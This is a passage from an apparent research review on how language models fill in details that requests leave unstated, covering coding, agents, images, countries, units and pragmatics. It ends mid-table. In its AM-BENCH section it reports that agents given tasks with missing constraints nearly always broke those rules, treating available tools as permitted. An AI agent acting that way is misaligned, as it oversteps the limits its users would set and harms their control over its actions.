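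The figure for existing prompts doesn't fit markedness well. Even when not asked, models met the 21 requirements that developers had written down more than twice as often as the rest. If people mention only what is unusual, models should have met them less often. This is probably because developers write defensively. They can't easily tell what a model would do anyway, and a prompt may have to handle thousands of inputs. Only three of the 21 were conditional, although models most need instructions for conditional requirements. Counting what developers put in their prompts would therefore be a poor way to find out what is unmarked.

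### Defaults that change without notice

Developers who leave a requirement unstated also risk that a new version of the model will no longer meet it. Yang and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3. When the version changed, accuracy fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, nearly twice the rate for stated ones. For example, when the prompt didn't ask for answers that were easy to skim, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to give them than the May version.

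Changing the prompt had a similar effect. The share of answers that met a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated as when it was stated.

Developers usually look for such problems by reading a few outputs. The number they need to read is

N = log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − r × f × n)

Here p is the desired chance of catching the problem, r is the share of inputs to which the requirement applies, f is how often the model fails on those inputs, and n is the chance that the developer notices a failure. If a requirement applies to 20% of inputs, the model fails on half of those, and the developer always notices, then the developer needs to see 29 outputs to have a 95% chance of catching the problem. If the model fails on only one in ten of those inputs, the developer needs to see 149.

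Stating every requirement works less well than expected because models meet a smaller share of requirements as the list grows. When a prompt contained a single requirement, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 met it 98.7% of the time on average. With 19 requirements, GPT-4o met 85.0% of them and Llama met 79.7%. Some requirements conflict, such as one that asks for text that is easy to skim and another that forbids the formatting this usually needs. The models met others less often for no obvious reason. For example, GPT-4o's use of analogies and examples when explaining code fell by 81.3%.

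Omitting requirements is still generally worse than crowding a prompt with them. Crowding lowered performance by about 14 points in GPT-4o and 19 in Llama, while omission lowered it by 22.6 points on average. It is more practical to leave out only what the model already does without being told. When Yang and colleagues used a search program to choose which requirements to include, Llama's accuracy rose by 3.8% and the prompts became more than 40% shorter. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle long lists better.

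### Ten programs that agree

Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, used programming tasks to test whether a model gives different answers when it is repeatedly given the same request and that request has several reasonable readings. Many of the tasks came from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises with tests that define the correct behaviour. They used versions of 378 exercises whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They treated two programs as equivalent if both gave the same output for every test input.

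They measure inconsistency as the chance that two randomly chosen programs for a task give different outputs on a randomly chosen input. Altering the descriptions made Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs 2.79 times as inconsistent on average. But all ten programs were equivalent for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the altered MBPP tasks, depending on the model and the kind of alteration. The average rose because programs for the remaining tasks differed more. For incomplete descriptions, which are closest to underspecified requests, all ten programs were equivalent in 66.1% of tasks for Claude, 56.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and 50.3% for Qwen3-32B.

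One original MBPP exercise shows why agreement among programs does not mean that a request was clear. It asks for the maximum value in a list of mixed types. A reasonable solution is:

```python
def max_val(items):
    return max(x for x in items if isinstance(x, (int, float)))
```

Given 3, 7.5 and the word "apple", this program returns 7.5. If `int` replaces `(int, float)`, it considers only whole numbers and returns 3. The description allows both interpretations. Claude's programs consistently returned the largest number of any kind, while the exercise's tests required the largest whole number. Ten programs that return 7.5 show that the model strongly favours one interpretation, but they don't show that the description left the choice open, because an explicit request for the largest number of any kind would have produced the same result.

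Ten samples are also too few to show that a model never produces another reading. If a model follows its most common reading 95% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) that ten independent samples will all follow it. When ten programs match, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that at most about 26% of further programs would differ. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which Richter and Papadakis estimate would cost over $391 for the 378 exercises with Claude.

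For 23% to 55% of the altered MBPP tasks, all ten programs were equivalent and wrong, compared with 10% to 16% of the originals. Software that asks the user for clarification only when the programs disagree would miss these cases.

It is less clear that the models chose badly. "Maximum value" more naturally refers to the largest number of any kind than to the largest whole number, so in this exercise the model probably followed the convention and the test required an unusual reading. Richter and Papadakis didn't give the altered descriptions to human programmers, whose solutions would show how often a wrong program reflects the ordinary reading.

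Worked examples can make up for details missing from a description. Descriptions in HumanEval, another collection of exercises, usually include sample inputs and outputs. Claude's first-attempt success rate fell by 5.0 points when those descriptions were underspecified, compared with 40.6 points for incomplete descriptions in MBPP.

### Missing goals, context and limits

A model working as an agent can change files and look things up, so it can do things the user would not have allowed. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a folder or writing a report from access logs. Each task had a full version and others in which the goal, the context (including which files to use) or the constraints (limits on what the agent may do or read) were ambiguous or missing. Five models ran in four harnesses, the software that gives a model its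 tools and manages its work, for 20,160 runs in total.

The researchers always judged the result against the full version. Completion means the agent did the work, compliance means it followed the constraints, and success requires both.

| Information in the task | Completion | Compliance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
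| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When a request didn't state its goal, agents rarely produced what the user wanted. In one task, the request identified a file but didn't say to count its lines, and no convention makes a line count the obvious thing to do with a file. Some runs also ended with an unanswered question and so counted as unfinished.

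When context was missing, agents did more than supply a default. They processed an average of about 174,000 tokens per run, compared with 107,000 when the context was complete, possibly because they were searching for the right sources and comparing them.

When constraints were missing, agents finished the work as often as before but almost always broke a rule. Huang and colleagues report that missing constraints lowered compliance by 94.0 points. The average drop across ambiguous and missing constraints was 73.0 points.

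The result shows that agents treat an available tool as a permitted one by default, though they can't be expected to follow a rule they have never seen, and the benchmark deliberately gave them tools that could break the rules. Whether this contradicts the first prediction depends on the rule. People seldom tell a colleague to stay out of files containing other people's passwords, because they take it for granted, and a model that filled in unmarked values would stay out of them too. But even a careful person could not guess a rule specific to one office. The benchmark does not separate these kinds of rule, and it has no human results for comparison.

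GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when given full instructions, but they ranked fourth and fifth on average across the six kinds of gap.

### Short questions about pictures

People also leave out information that they think a picture supplies. In *What Users Leave Unsaid*, Choi, Son and colleagues (2026) collected 653 questions with images from Korean websites. In one, a user asks "How do I remove this?" about a metal fitting left in a ceiling. A language model with web search rewrote each question to make it explicit, and three people checked the rewrites. In the rewrite of this question, the user explains that they have taken down a white ceiling hook and want to detach the remaining metal part.

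All six models tested on both versions scored higher on the explicit questions, by about 8 to 22 points. GPT-5 rose from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Web search helped less, bringing GPT-5 to about 55.6% on the original questions, two points below its score on the explicit ones without search.

These gains overstate the effect of the missing words, because the rewrites also identified some of what the picture showed. One changed a question about "baby dragons" into a question about the game Genshin Impact, which the model would otherwise have had to recognise itself. Working out what "this" refers to also differs from choosing a default, because the user meant one particular object and the model had to find it rather than supply the usual value.

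*Understanding and supporting how developers prompt for LLM-powered code editing in practice* describes a tool that infers the context missing from short requests to edit code. On real requests, the tool made the edits 27% more accurate without asking the user for more information.

### Python by default

Some technical defaults are as strong as those for people in pictures. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models programming tasks that didn't name a language. Each model used Python in its answers to between 90% and 97% of the tasks. On AixBench, a collection of tasks originally written for Java, Python's share was only 39% to 78%, and two models used Java most. The descriptions didn't mention Java, so other features of the tasks must have suggested it, much as a profession suggests a gender.

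The researchers then chose five projects they considered poorly suited to Python, including a trading platform that must respond very quickly. Python was still the most common language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and no model used Rust, a language designed for speed and safe use of memory. When asked to name the best language for each project, the models seldom ranked Python highly. Their first recommendation matched the language they used most in only 7 of the 40 combinations.

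This counts against typicality as an explanation, at least for these projects. The models could apparently name languages suited to a fast trading platform but didn't use them by default. But the most suitable language is not always the most typical one, and nobody asked programmers which language they associate with such a project.

Models also preferred established libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. They used the numerical library NumPy for 192 of 305 tasks whose reference solution didn't need it. Flask appeared in 88% of the web server programs, and FastAPI, which had recently been growing faster, in 9%. The prompts for the tasks with reference solutions told models to use an outside library, but looser wording gave similar results.

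The second prediction, that models supply a value more often than it occurs, holds for Python. According to Twist and colleagues, Python first had the most contributors on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, so an even sample of public code would contain a more balanced mix of languages than the models produce. They suspect that model developers favoured Python when selecting training data or in later training. Either would produce the excess even if what users leave unsaid had no effect.

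### Which country's rules apply

The answer to a question about tax or employment law usually depends on the country. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, sent 60 short prompts, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", to seven American and Chinese models. When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of responses to English prompts used American rules, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts used Chinese rules.

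Without that requirement, the models often avoided choosing a country. When prompted in English, the American models applied American rules 29.2% of the time, compared several countries 35.0% of the time and gave only general principles 34.6% of the time. Whether English speakers get too many American answers depends on whether the baseline is native speakers, most of whom live in the United States, or everyone who uses English, most of whom live elsewhere.

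Models also often give American answers to questions in other languages. In *Location Not Found*, Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026) asked 32 models 44 questions, such as what the legal drinking age is, in 12 languages. In languages other than English, 50% of the responses included the American answer. If the models had always given the local answer, 26% would have, because some local answers match the American one.

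The most common pattern was to give the correct local answer and add the American one, so it doesn't follow that half of the responses assumed an American user. The American answer replaced the local one in only 6.5% of responses. Instruction tuning increased the American share, and this increase closely tracked the number of answers that models listed. These models seem to mention the United States more often as an example of another country than because they assume the user lives there.

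*Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) added a sentence placing the patient in the United States to test whether the model already assumed that location. The sentence raised the share of answers recommending the emergency room from 20% to 96.7% in Chinese and from 0% to 73.3% in Hindi. In English the share rose only from 30% to 40%, which could be chance with 30 answers per condition. The small change suggests that the model already assumed an American patient in English. But location alone doesn't seem to explain the answers, because the English and Chinese rates were still far apart when both prompts named the United States.

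Evaluators increasingly penalize models for assuming an American setting without saying so. *WildSEEK* (2026) marks down answers that present American law or institutions as standard when the question doesn't indicate a country, unless the answer clearly says they are American. According to *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026), models also prefer American spelling and vocabulary when the prompt is neutral, and asking for British English reduces this preference but doesn't always remove it.

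### Kilometres, miles and dollars

Units are a better test of convention because countries set them independently of what models write. Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven models for distances and food prices without specifying units. The models always used kilometres for cities in Germany, Russia, China and Japan, but used miles 73% of the time for American cities. They always gave food prices per pound for the United States and per kilogram for other countries.

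The models used the unit that is conventional in the place in question, as local markedness predicts. A general default would have produced the same unit everywhere. The convention can also come from the subject. When giving economic output per person for 148 countries, the models used US dollars 80% of the time and the local currency only 17%. International statistics also usually report this figure in US dollars.

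When a question gives no place, the units a model uses may not match the country it would guess for the user. In *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) asked models questions about images, such as the temperature on a thermometer. When asked separately where the user came from, the models mostly declined to guess, but they named the United States more often than any other country. Yet they usually answered the image questions in metric units, which Americans seldom use in daily life. Given one clue about the user's country, the best models identified it about 80% of the time, but their choice of units improved much more slowly.

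Word frequency does not explain the metric default either. In a large collection of web text, metric units made up about 60% of the mentions for distance and temperature and half for size, but only about 30% for speed. Frequency did match the default for prices, where dollars appeared about twice as often as all the other tested currencies combined and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave every price in dollars.

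### What a test of convention would need

A convention is a plausible unmarked value for a task, since people who want the usual thing have little reason to say so. But outside the studies of units, researchers mostly judged what was conventional by their own sense of the task or by what the models did. If a requirement counts as conventional because models meet it without being asked, the first prediction is true by definition.

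A proper test would start with real requests from people who have confirmed what they wanted. Researchers could then calculate marking rates from those requests instead of from captions or news text.

The most useful requirements would be those where most people want one value but nearly always state it, while people who want the other value usually leave it unsaid. Frequency then predicts the more common value as the default while omission predicts the other, and sharpening a preference for the more common value cannot reverse it.

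Researchers would need to measure typicality separately. They could ask a separate group of programmers to rate how typical each language is of a trading platform or a web server, as Rosch's students rated birds. They would also have to fix the list of requirements before running any model and exclude those that the task already implies, such as explaining what a piece of code is for. Comparing a base model with its tuned version would help show which defaults came from the way people write and which developers added later.

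## Whether models notice unusual wording

The third prediction is that a model given an unusual description will produce an unusual case. A person told that Bill "caused the car to stop" suspects that he didn't just press the brake, because the speaker didn't use the shorter, more usual "stopped the car."

A model can be sensitive to wording without drawing the same inference. Image models drew very different people for "someone" and "a human being", but neither phrase suggests an unusual person, so the difference isn't evidence that the models draw this inference. A proper test needs two wordings that are true of the same events, one of them needlessly roundabout.

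### Making an audience laugh

*Computational models of pragmatic reasoning with flexible generation of meaning and expression* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) reports such a test on 15 short scenarios. Each scenario had an ordinary sentence, a roundabout one such as "Black Bart caused the sheriff to die", and two paraphrases of what the speaker might have meant, one describing a typical situation and the other an atypical one. The test used summer 2023 versions of GPT-3.5-turbo.

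When the researchers simply asked which paraphrase was closer to the speaker's meaning, the model almost always chose the typical one, whichever sentence it had read. Its apparently perfect performance on the ordinary sentences is therefore not evidence that it noticed the wording, since a program that ignored the wording and always picked the typical situation would give the same answers.

They then split the task into steps using blocking, the idea from linguistics that if a simpler expression for a meaning exists, hearers assume a more complicated one means something else.

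1. For each of the two paraphrases, the language model writes three short, natural ways of saying it, without seeing the speaker's sentence.
2. The model compares each of these with the speaker's sentence. If any of them is simpler, the procedure rules that paraphrase out.
3. The model ranks the two situations by how typical they are.
4. A fixed rule selects the more typical of the paraphrases that remain.

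For example, in an item from a later part of the study, a speaker is asked about a friend's performance at a talent show and answers, "Alex caused the audience to laugh." Alex may have done it on purpose, for example by telling a joke, or by mistake. To express the first meaning, the language model might suggest "Alex made the audience laugh". That is simpler than what the speaker said, so the procedure rules out the first meaning. For the second, the model might suggest "Alex made the audience laugh by mistake", which is no simpler, so the procedure selects the second meaning. (The suggestions in this example are invented.)

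If the speaker had said "Alex made the audience laugh", there would have been no simpler way to express either meaning. Both would have remained possible, and the procedure would have chosen the joke because it is more typical.

| | Correct on ordinary wording | Correct on roundabout wording |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | nearly always | almost never |
| Blocking procedure | about 80% | about 80% |

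GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy on the direct question, averaged over the two wordings, was no better than guessing. The model could judge which of two sentences was simpler and which of two situations was more typical well enough for the procedure to work, but it did not combine these judgements when asked directly.

The 80% figure is probably somewhat too high. Tsvilodub and colleagues discarded the runs in which the procedure ruled out both paraphrases. They also adjusted the instructions for comparing complexity while developing the procedure, because under some phrasings the model tended to call one sentence more complex even when the two were nearly the same. The model was better at judging typicality, and in a manual check of 62 cases it ranked the situations correctly about 93% of the time.

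### How people treat roundabout sentences

Nobody asked people to interpret the 15 scenarios, so it is unclear how far 80% is from human performance. Tsvilodub and colleagues did collect answers from 285 people for a second set of 24 scenarios, which included roundabout sentences like the one about Alex, along with answers that were irrelevant, too short or too long. People preferred the implied meaning, but in the study's statistical analysis, which pools all these kinds of sentence, they still gave literal answers about 58% as often as implied ones. A model that treated every roundabout sentence as a hint would therefore not behave like a person either.

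People also have trouble saying what is odd about such sentences. In another experiment, participants judged whether a speaker had broken various rules of conversation. For most kinds of sentence, they most often said the speaker had broken the rules about speaking clearly and briefly. This was not true of the roundabout sentences, even though their phrasing was the only odd thing about them.

Another 34 people rated how natural different sentences were as descriptions of a given situation. For atypical situations, they rated the ordinary wording higher than the roundabout one. This limits how much the third prediction matters for requests. Someone who wants a picture of a comedian getting a laugh by accident will most likely say that it was an accident, rather than rely on "caused the audience to laugh" to convey it.

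For the second set, the researchers extended their procedure to look for broken rules of conversation as well as simpler alternatives. This raised accuracy for GPT-3.5-turbo and the small Llama 3.1 8B, but not for the stronger GPT-4o. Perhaps GPT-4o already drew the inferences that the steps were supposed to supply. Since the comparison covers several kinds of implied meaning, it does not show whether GPT-4o notices roundabout wording in particular.

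### Earlier tests and newer models

Two studies from 2024 tested related abilities in older models. Cong (2024), in *Manner implicatures in large language models*, looked for inferences from wording by measuring how unexpected each sentence was to a model, comparing the model's internal representations of sentences, and asking the model directly. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, describe the outcome as persistent failures.

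The other study, *Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (Wildenburg, Hanna and Pezzelle, 2024), tested whether models notice that a sentence leaves something open. A model that doesn't notice has no reason to treat its own reading as a guess. The researchers assembled DUST, a collection of 2,123 pairs of sentences, each with a less specific sentence, such as "Don't spend too much", and a more specific version, such as "Don't spend too much cash". They put both sentences into a short text that labelled one as underspecified, and checked whether a model found the text more probable when the label was on the correct sentence. Mistral 7B did so for 74% of the texts, Llama 2 for 65% and GPT-2 XL for 53%, where guessing would give 50%.

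A second experiment tested the models without mentioning underspecification. After "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope", either man could have the telescope, so a model should rate "Danny had a telescope" and "Andrei had a telescope" about equally likely. If the sentence makes clear who has the telescope, the model should strongly prefer one. But the models' preferences were no weaker after underspecified sentences than after clear ones.

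Wildenburg and colleagues suggest that the models assign a default reading to open sentences. The models also often preferred the wrong continuation after a settled sentence, so part of the problem may be that they misunderstood the settled sentences. Most of the sentences in this experiment have two distinct meanings, unlike "a person", which just leaves details out. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about how models handle missing details.

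More recent models have had harder tests, though on other kinds of implied meaning. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models up to GPT-5.4 on 271 examples. In one, Bo offers to help and Aya replies, "I think Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks," which implies that Bo could buy them. On invented exchanges like this one, GPT-5.4 with reasoning on did best, recognising the implied belief 81% of the time, compared with 91% for people. On excerpts from real conversations, Llama 3.3 70B did best with 60%, compared with 78% for people, and the other leading models did worse than chance.

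The models were most accurate on sentences with "some", which usually implies "not all". However, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B got all of these items right even when the researchers removed the sentence and its context and asked only whether the implied belief was true. Their success could come from knowing what is usually true, much as GPT-3.5-turbo chose the typical paraphrase regardless of the speaker's words.

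None of these examples depends on roundabout phrasing, so they don't show whether the third prediction holds for newer models. A model that can write out its reasoning before answering could carry out the blocking steps itself, but it may not do so unless asked.

Prompts can supply some of what is missing. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) puts a summary of Grice's theory, or of a rival account, relevance theory, before the question. Hota and Jokinen stated the user's implied intention in the prompt, and participants rated the models' answers as more relevant and of higher quality than answers to the plain prompt.

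### "White president"

Wording can also be unusual because it states what everyone would have assumed. In American English, "Black president" is a familiar phrase, while "white president" sounds odd where "president" would do. This is not a strict test of the third prediction, since "white" adds information, but a hearer may still wonder why the speaker mentioned it. Such additions also change what models produce. Image models drew different sofas when the prompt specified white users, and language models completed a sentence differently when it called a neighbour heterosexual.

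This causes a problem for tests of bias, many of which insert the name of a group into a sentence template and check whether the model's response changes. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when one of the groups is white. The researchers used three sets of templates and six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and white. They trained ten models, from RoBERTa to Llama 3 8B, to label sentences as negative, neutral or positive, repeating the training five times for each model. They then had the trained models label the completed templates.

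They counted two kinds of error. A model can label a positive or neutral sentence as negative, or a negative or neutral sentence as positive. For each kind,

gap = error rate for one group − average error rate across the six groups

If a group has a gap above zero for wrongly negative labels and below zero for wrongly positive ones, the model appears to view that group unfavourably. The results for white were:

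| Templates | Wrongly negative labels | Wrongly positive labels |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about a group's culture and heritage, plus general ones | More than average in most models | Fewer than average in all models |
| Neutral job descriptions | More than average in RoBERTa and Llama 2, near average in the others | Fewer than average in all models |
| Short statements about a person | More than average in many models | Fewer than average in many models |

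Of the six groups, white always had the highest or lowest rate of wrongly positive labels, averaged over a model's five training runs. The pattern also appeared, with more noise, when the researchers prompted six models to label the first set of templates without the extra training. One of these, Qwen 2.5 7B, labelled up to 92% of the sentences correctly, so the pattern isn't confined to models that are bad at the task.

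Kohankhaki and colleagues doubt that language models are prejudiced against white people, though the test appears to show it. They conjecture that sentences calling someone white are unfamiliar to the models, because writers usually leave whiteness unmentioned, and that the models make more errors on unfamiliar sentences. To confirm this, they say, researchers would probably have to train a model from scratch on text that mentions race equally readily for every group, which would be very expensive.

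Two further experiments, using templates about sexuality and gender, support the conjecture. "Heterosexual" and male terms produced a similar pattern, although the gaps for male terms were less often statistically significant. Older results also support it. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study, Kohankhaki and colleagues note that Gopher, a language model from 2021, tended to label text about Black, white and Muslim people as toxic more often than text about other groups. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Bai and colleagues, in which models' text about Black and white people had the least positive tone both before and after training on human feedback.

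Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation, because sentences about African Americans often showed the same pattern of errors, even though writers readily mention that group's race. A simple alternative is that writers who specify "white" are often writing about racial conflict, as are many who specify "Black", so both words lead a model to treat a sentence as more negative. This would still be an effect of markedness, because it depends on writers leaving whiteness out of ordinary descriptions.

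Some of the templates also change meaning depending on which group is named. "It was a splendid show of … heritage" is labeled positive. With "Hispanic" it describes a pleasant festival, but with "white" many readers would take it as a political statement, so a negative label may be more accurate than the template's own. The job descriptions avoid this problem, since "A white cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons" is odd but harmless. Most models did not label the white examples of these as negative more often than average, which suggests that connotations like these account for part of the effect.

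If so, these models do pick up something from an unnecessary "white", even though GPT-3.5-turbo missed the hint in "caused to". The difference may be that phrases like "white heritage" already appear in the training text, so a model can learn their connotations directly, without working out why a speaker chose them. A newly composed roundabout sentence isn't in that text, so the model would have to infer the reason for the wording.

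Researchers can partly correct the bias tests by adding a version that names no group, such as "a CEO" alongside "a white CEO". Kohankhaki and colleagues point out that the plain version isn't a pure measure of how the model treats white people either, because writers use "CEO" on its own for people of different races.

### When a default overrides the request

All the failures so far concern hints. It is more serious if a user explicitly asks for something unusual and the model supplies the usual thing anyway. A bad guess about something the user left open doesn't contradict the request, but overriding an instruction is an error even if the default would have been sensible without it.

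Some models follow all instructions poorly, so a count of ignored instructions can't show that a default caused them. A better test compares explicit requests for the usual value with explicit requests for the unusual one. In Dai and colleagues' results for Qwen-Image, mentioned earlier, the model followed requests for a stereotype far more reliably than requests for its opposite. A general failure to follow instructions would affect both, so most of the difference must come from the default or from whatever produced it. When the model drew a man for "a woman mover", it could presumably draw both women and movers, and failed only to combine them.

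The best-known examples of overriding involve objects. In 2024, users of image generators struggled to get a glass of wine filled to the brim, or a clock showing a time other than about ten past ten. The likely source is the photographs the models learned from. People pour wine well below the rim, and advertisers set watches to about ten past ten so that the hands frame the maker's name.

In a restaurant, "a full glass of wine" means a normal serving, so a model that draws that amount has arguably interpreted the phrase as most people would. The same defense doesn't apply when the request says "filled to the brim", because that wording rules out a normal serving.

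In the clock example, the model may never have learned which hand positions mean "twenty to four", because captions seldom state the time on a clock face. It still has to put the hands somewhere, and nearly every clock photograph it has seen shows ten past ten. In that case the default fills a gap in the model's knowledge rather than overriding an instruction it could have followed. A tester could distinguish these two cases by asking for many different times. If the model sometimes draws twenty to four correctly, it has at least part of the skill, and if most of its errors still show ten past ten, the default is interfering.

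Users obtained full wine glasses from OpenAI's 4o image generation soon after its release in March 2025, so at least that limit is not permanent. Such pictures show that a model can succeed, but measuring how often it does would take hundreds of requests for different fill levels and clock times. The evidence that models still override unusual requests is therefore stronger for pictures of people than for glasses and clocks. However, the figures for people come from Qwen-Image, a 2025 model, and newer commercial systems such as GPT Image 2 may follow such requests more reliably.

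Language models have a related weakness when a speaker takes back something implied. In the example about the drinks, Aya can add, "Though they must have gotten around to it by now," which should make Bo less sure that Cai needs help. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues checked whether models lowered their confidence after additions like this. In real conversations, the best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, did so in 84% of cases, compared with 92% for people. Models did better when the addition explicitly denied the implied belief, but in most cases they still fell short of 100%.

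GPT-5.4 seemed especially unlikely to revise its judgments. In the real conversations, it kept its original judgment 96% of the time after an irrelevant remark, but adjusted its confidence correctly only 32% of the time after a remark that strengthened or weakened the implied belief. The measurement may partly explain this. The researchers estimated GPT-5.4's confidence from ten true-or-false answers, so a small change might not show up. If the model had already answered "true" all ten times, a remark that strengthened the belief could not raise the score.

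Overriding the user's wording is much less of a problem when a language model only has to write what the user describes, as Gillespie found when he asked chatbots for love stories about two men.

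## Inferring what the user wants from what was left out

Suppose a user asks a model to translate a staff handbook into Spanish and doesn't say whether to address employees with the formal *usted* or the informal *tú*. The translation has to use one of them. The user may want a particular one, and the fact that they didn't say so is some evidence of which.

### Silence as evidence

By Bayes' rule, a model can combine how often people want each value with how often people who want it leave it unsaid:

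P(wanted value | silence) ∝ P(wanted value) × P(silence | wanted value)

This has the same form as the marking-rate formula for training data, but its rates have to come from requests and concern what people want rather than what exists.

Suppose 80 of 100 users want *usted* and 8 of them say so, while the other 20 want *tú* and 16 of them say so. Of the 76 who don't state a preference, 72 want *usted*. *Usted* is therefore right for about 95% of them, compared with 80% of all users.

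That calculation assumes that silent users know what they want and expect the model to supply it. Some users don't care, in which case neither pronoun is wrong. Others haven't thought about it, so we can't infer from their silence what they would choose if they did. Suppose 4 of the 72 users counted as wanting *usted* hadn't thought about it and would prefer *tú* if they did. *Usted* would then be wrong for 8 of the 76 silent users, or about 10%.

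Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on how often omissions mislead models in practice. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, three junior researchers spent two weeks using a deep research agent, which searches the web and writes a long report with citations. When an answer was unsatisfactory, they rewrote the question and tried again. In 176 of 203 such cases, the final question contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked a limit such as a period or place, 37% lacked a precise technical term and 33% lacked a preference about the answer.

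In these cases, "the usual" was evidently not good enough. But the logs don't show whether researchers hadn't thought of a detail or expected the agent to assume it. They also cover only questions that failed the first time, so they don't show how often leaving something out does no harm.

### When the user's usual is not the model's

Now suppose the request comes from an industry where *tú* is normal at work. Of 100 users there, 80 want *tú* and 8 of them say so. The other 20 want *usted*, and 16 of them say so. That leaves 76 users who don't specify, and 72 of them, about 95%, want *tú*. A model that relies on the general figures will be 95% confident that these users want *usted*, and it will be wrong about most of them.

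Taking silence into account here raised the model's confidence in the wrong answer from 80% to 95%. People who share a convention have the least reason to mention it, so an outsider gets no warning.

Users can also adapt to the model. If they learn that it always writes *usted*, more of those who want *tú* will say so. If 19 of the 20 did, *tú* would be the right choice for only about 1 in 73 silent users. A default can therefore become more reliable just because people know about it, even if it started out arbitrary. But if a new version has a different default, users who relied on the old one will get something they didn't want.

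### One best guess for everybody

If a model knows only that its users sent the same words, its best guess is the same for all of them. In the first example, all 76 silent users get *usted*, including the 8 who would be happier with *tú*. Varying the answer would not help those 8 much. A model that wrote *usted* 90% of the time and *tú* 10%, to match the share of users who want each, would be right about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 90% if it always wrote *usted*.

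So some of the uniformity in models' outputs is what sensible guesses about each user's wishes would produce. This conflicts with targets for the whole set of outputs, such as showing a realistic mix of people in pictures of nurses, because those targets don't measure whether each output matches what its user wants. The conflict is smaller when users don't care about the detail they left out, since varying it doesn't make the output worse for them.

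More evidence about each user would allow different guesses. If the handbook's English text is full of jokes and first names, for example, *tú* becomes more likely.

### When to ask

Asking the user replaces the guess with an answer, at a price. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

Here p is the chance that the guess is wrong, L is the loss from a wrong guess and c is the loss from asking the question. Suppose p is 10% and the question takes two minutes of the user's time. If a wrong guess means 30 minutes of rework, guessing loses three minutes on average, so the model should ask. If the rework takes only 10 minutes, guessing loses one minute on average, so the model should proceed. The break-even point is 20 minutes of rework.

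The rule assumes that a question always gets a useful answer. If only half do, asking prevents half of the expected loss, and the break-even point doubles to 40 minutes. A question can also delay the work for longer than it takes to answer. If the user has gone to lunch, a two-minute question may hold up the work for an hour.

The hardest part is estimating p, the chance of error. In the industry where *tú* is normal, the model would estimate p at 5%, making the expected loss from 30 minutes of rework 1.5 minutes. It would therefore not ask, and it would nearly always be wrong. Generating several answers and checking whether they agree may not reveal the problem, since models often wrote ten equivalent programs that were all wrong.

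When one wrong guess would do much more harm than another, the most likely value may not be the best guess. Most people who ask for a biscuit recipe can eat nuts, but a recipe without nuts suits nearly all of them and is much safer for those who can't. Choosing the safer value can make it unnecessary to ask the user.

The model can also proceed and state its assumption: "I've used *usted* throughout." If reading that takes 15 seconds, and a user who spots the problem immediately needs only 10 minutes to fix it instead of 30, the average time lost is 1.25 minutes, compared with two for asking and three for guessing without comment. The note helps only if the user reads it while the choice is still easy to reverse, for example before an agent emails the handbook to every employee.

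### Research agents that don't notice

A model has to notice that something is missing before it can ask about it or state an assumption. To test this, Wen and colleagues took questions from three existing collections written for deep research agents. A language model removed limits on scope, replaced technical terms with general words, removed preferences about the answer, or did all three. The researchers checked the rewritten questions by hand. Three agents answered both the original and rewritten questions, and another model scored the answers against what the original question asked for.

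When requests left out every kind of detail, scores fell by between 26% and 65%, depending on the agent and collection. Leaving out scope or terminology usually lowered scores more than leaving out preferences. The agents' citations supported their claims about as well as before, so a user would see a well-sourced report that answered a different question from the one they meant.

One question asked about inhaled tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, for patients bleeding after a tonsillectomy. When the researchers removed the mention of tonsils, the agent DR Tulu gave an answer mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42. A surgeon on a tonsil ward might well leave that detail out because it is obvious there. The researchers also removed "moderate-to-severe" from a question about eczema treated with methotrexate. In that case, the usual reading matched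 the missing detail. The answer still covered moderate and severe cases, and its score stayed at 1.00.

In 34 of the 36 combinations of agent, collection and missing information, the most common outcome was that the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. The results for one collection, ResearchQA, with every kind of detail removed, were:

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Did not notice |
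|---|---|---|---|
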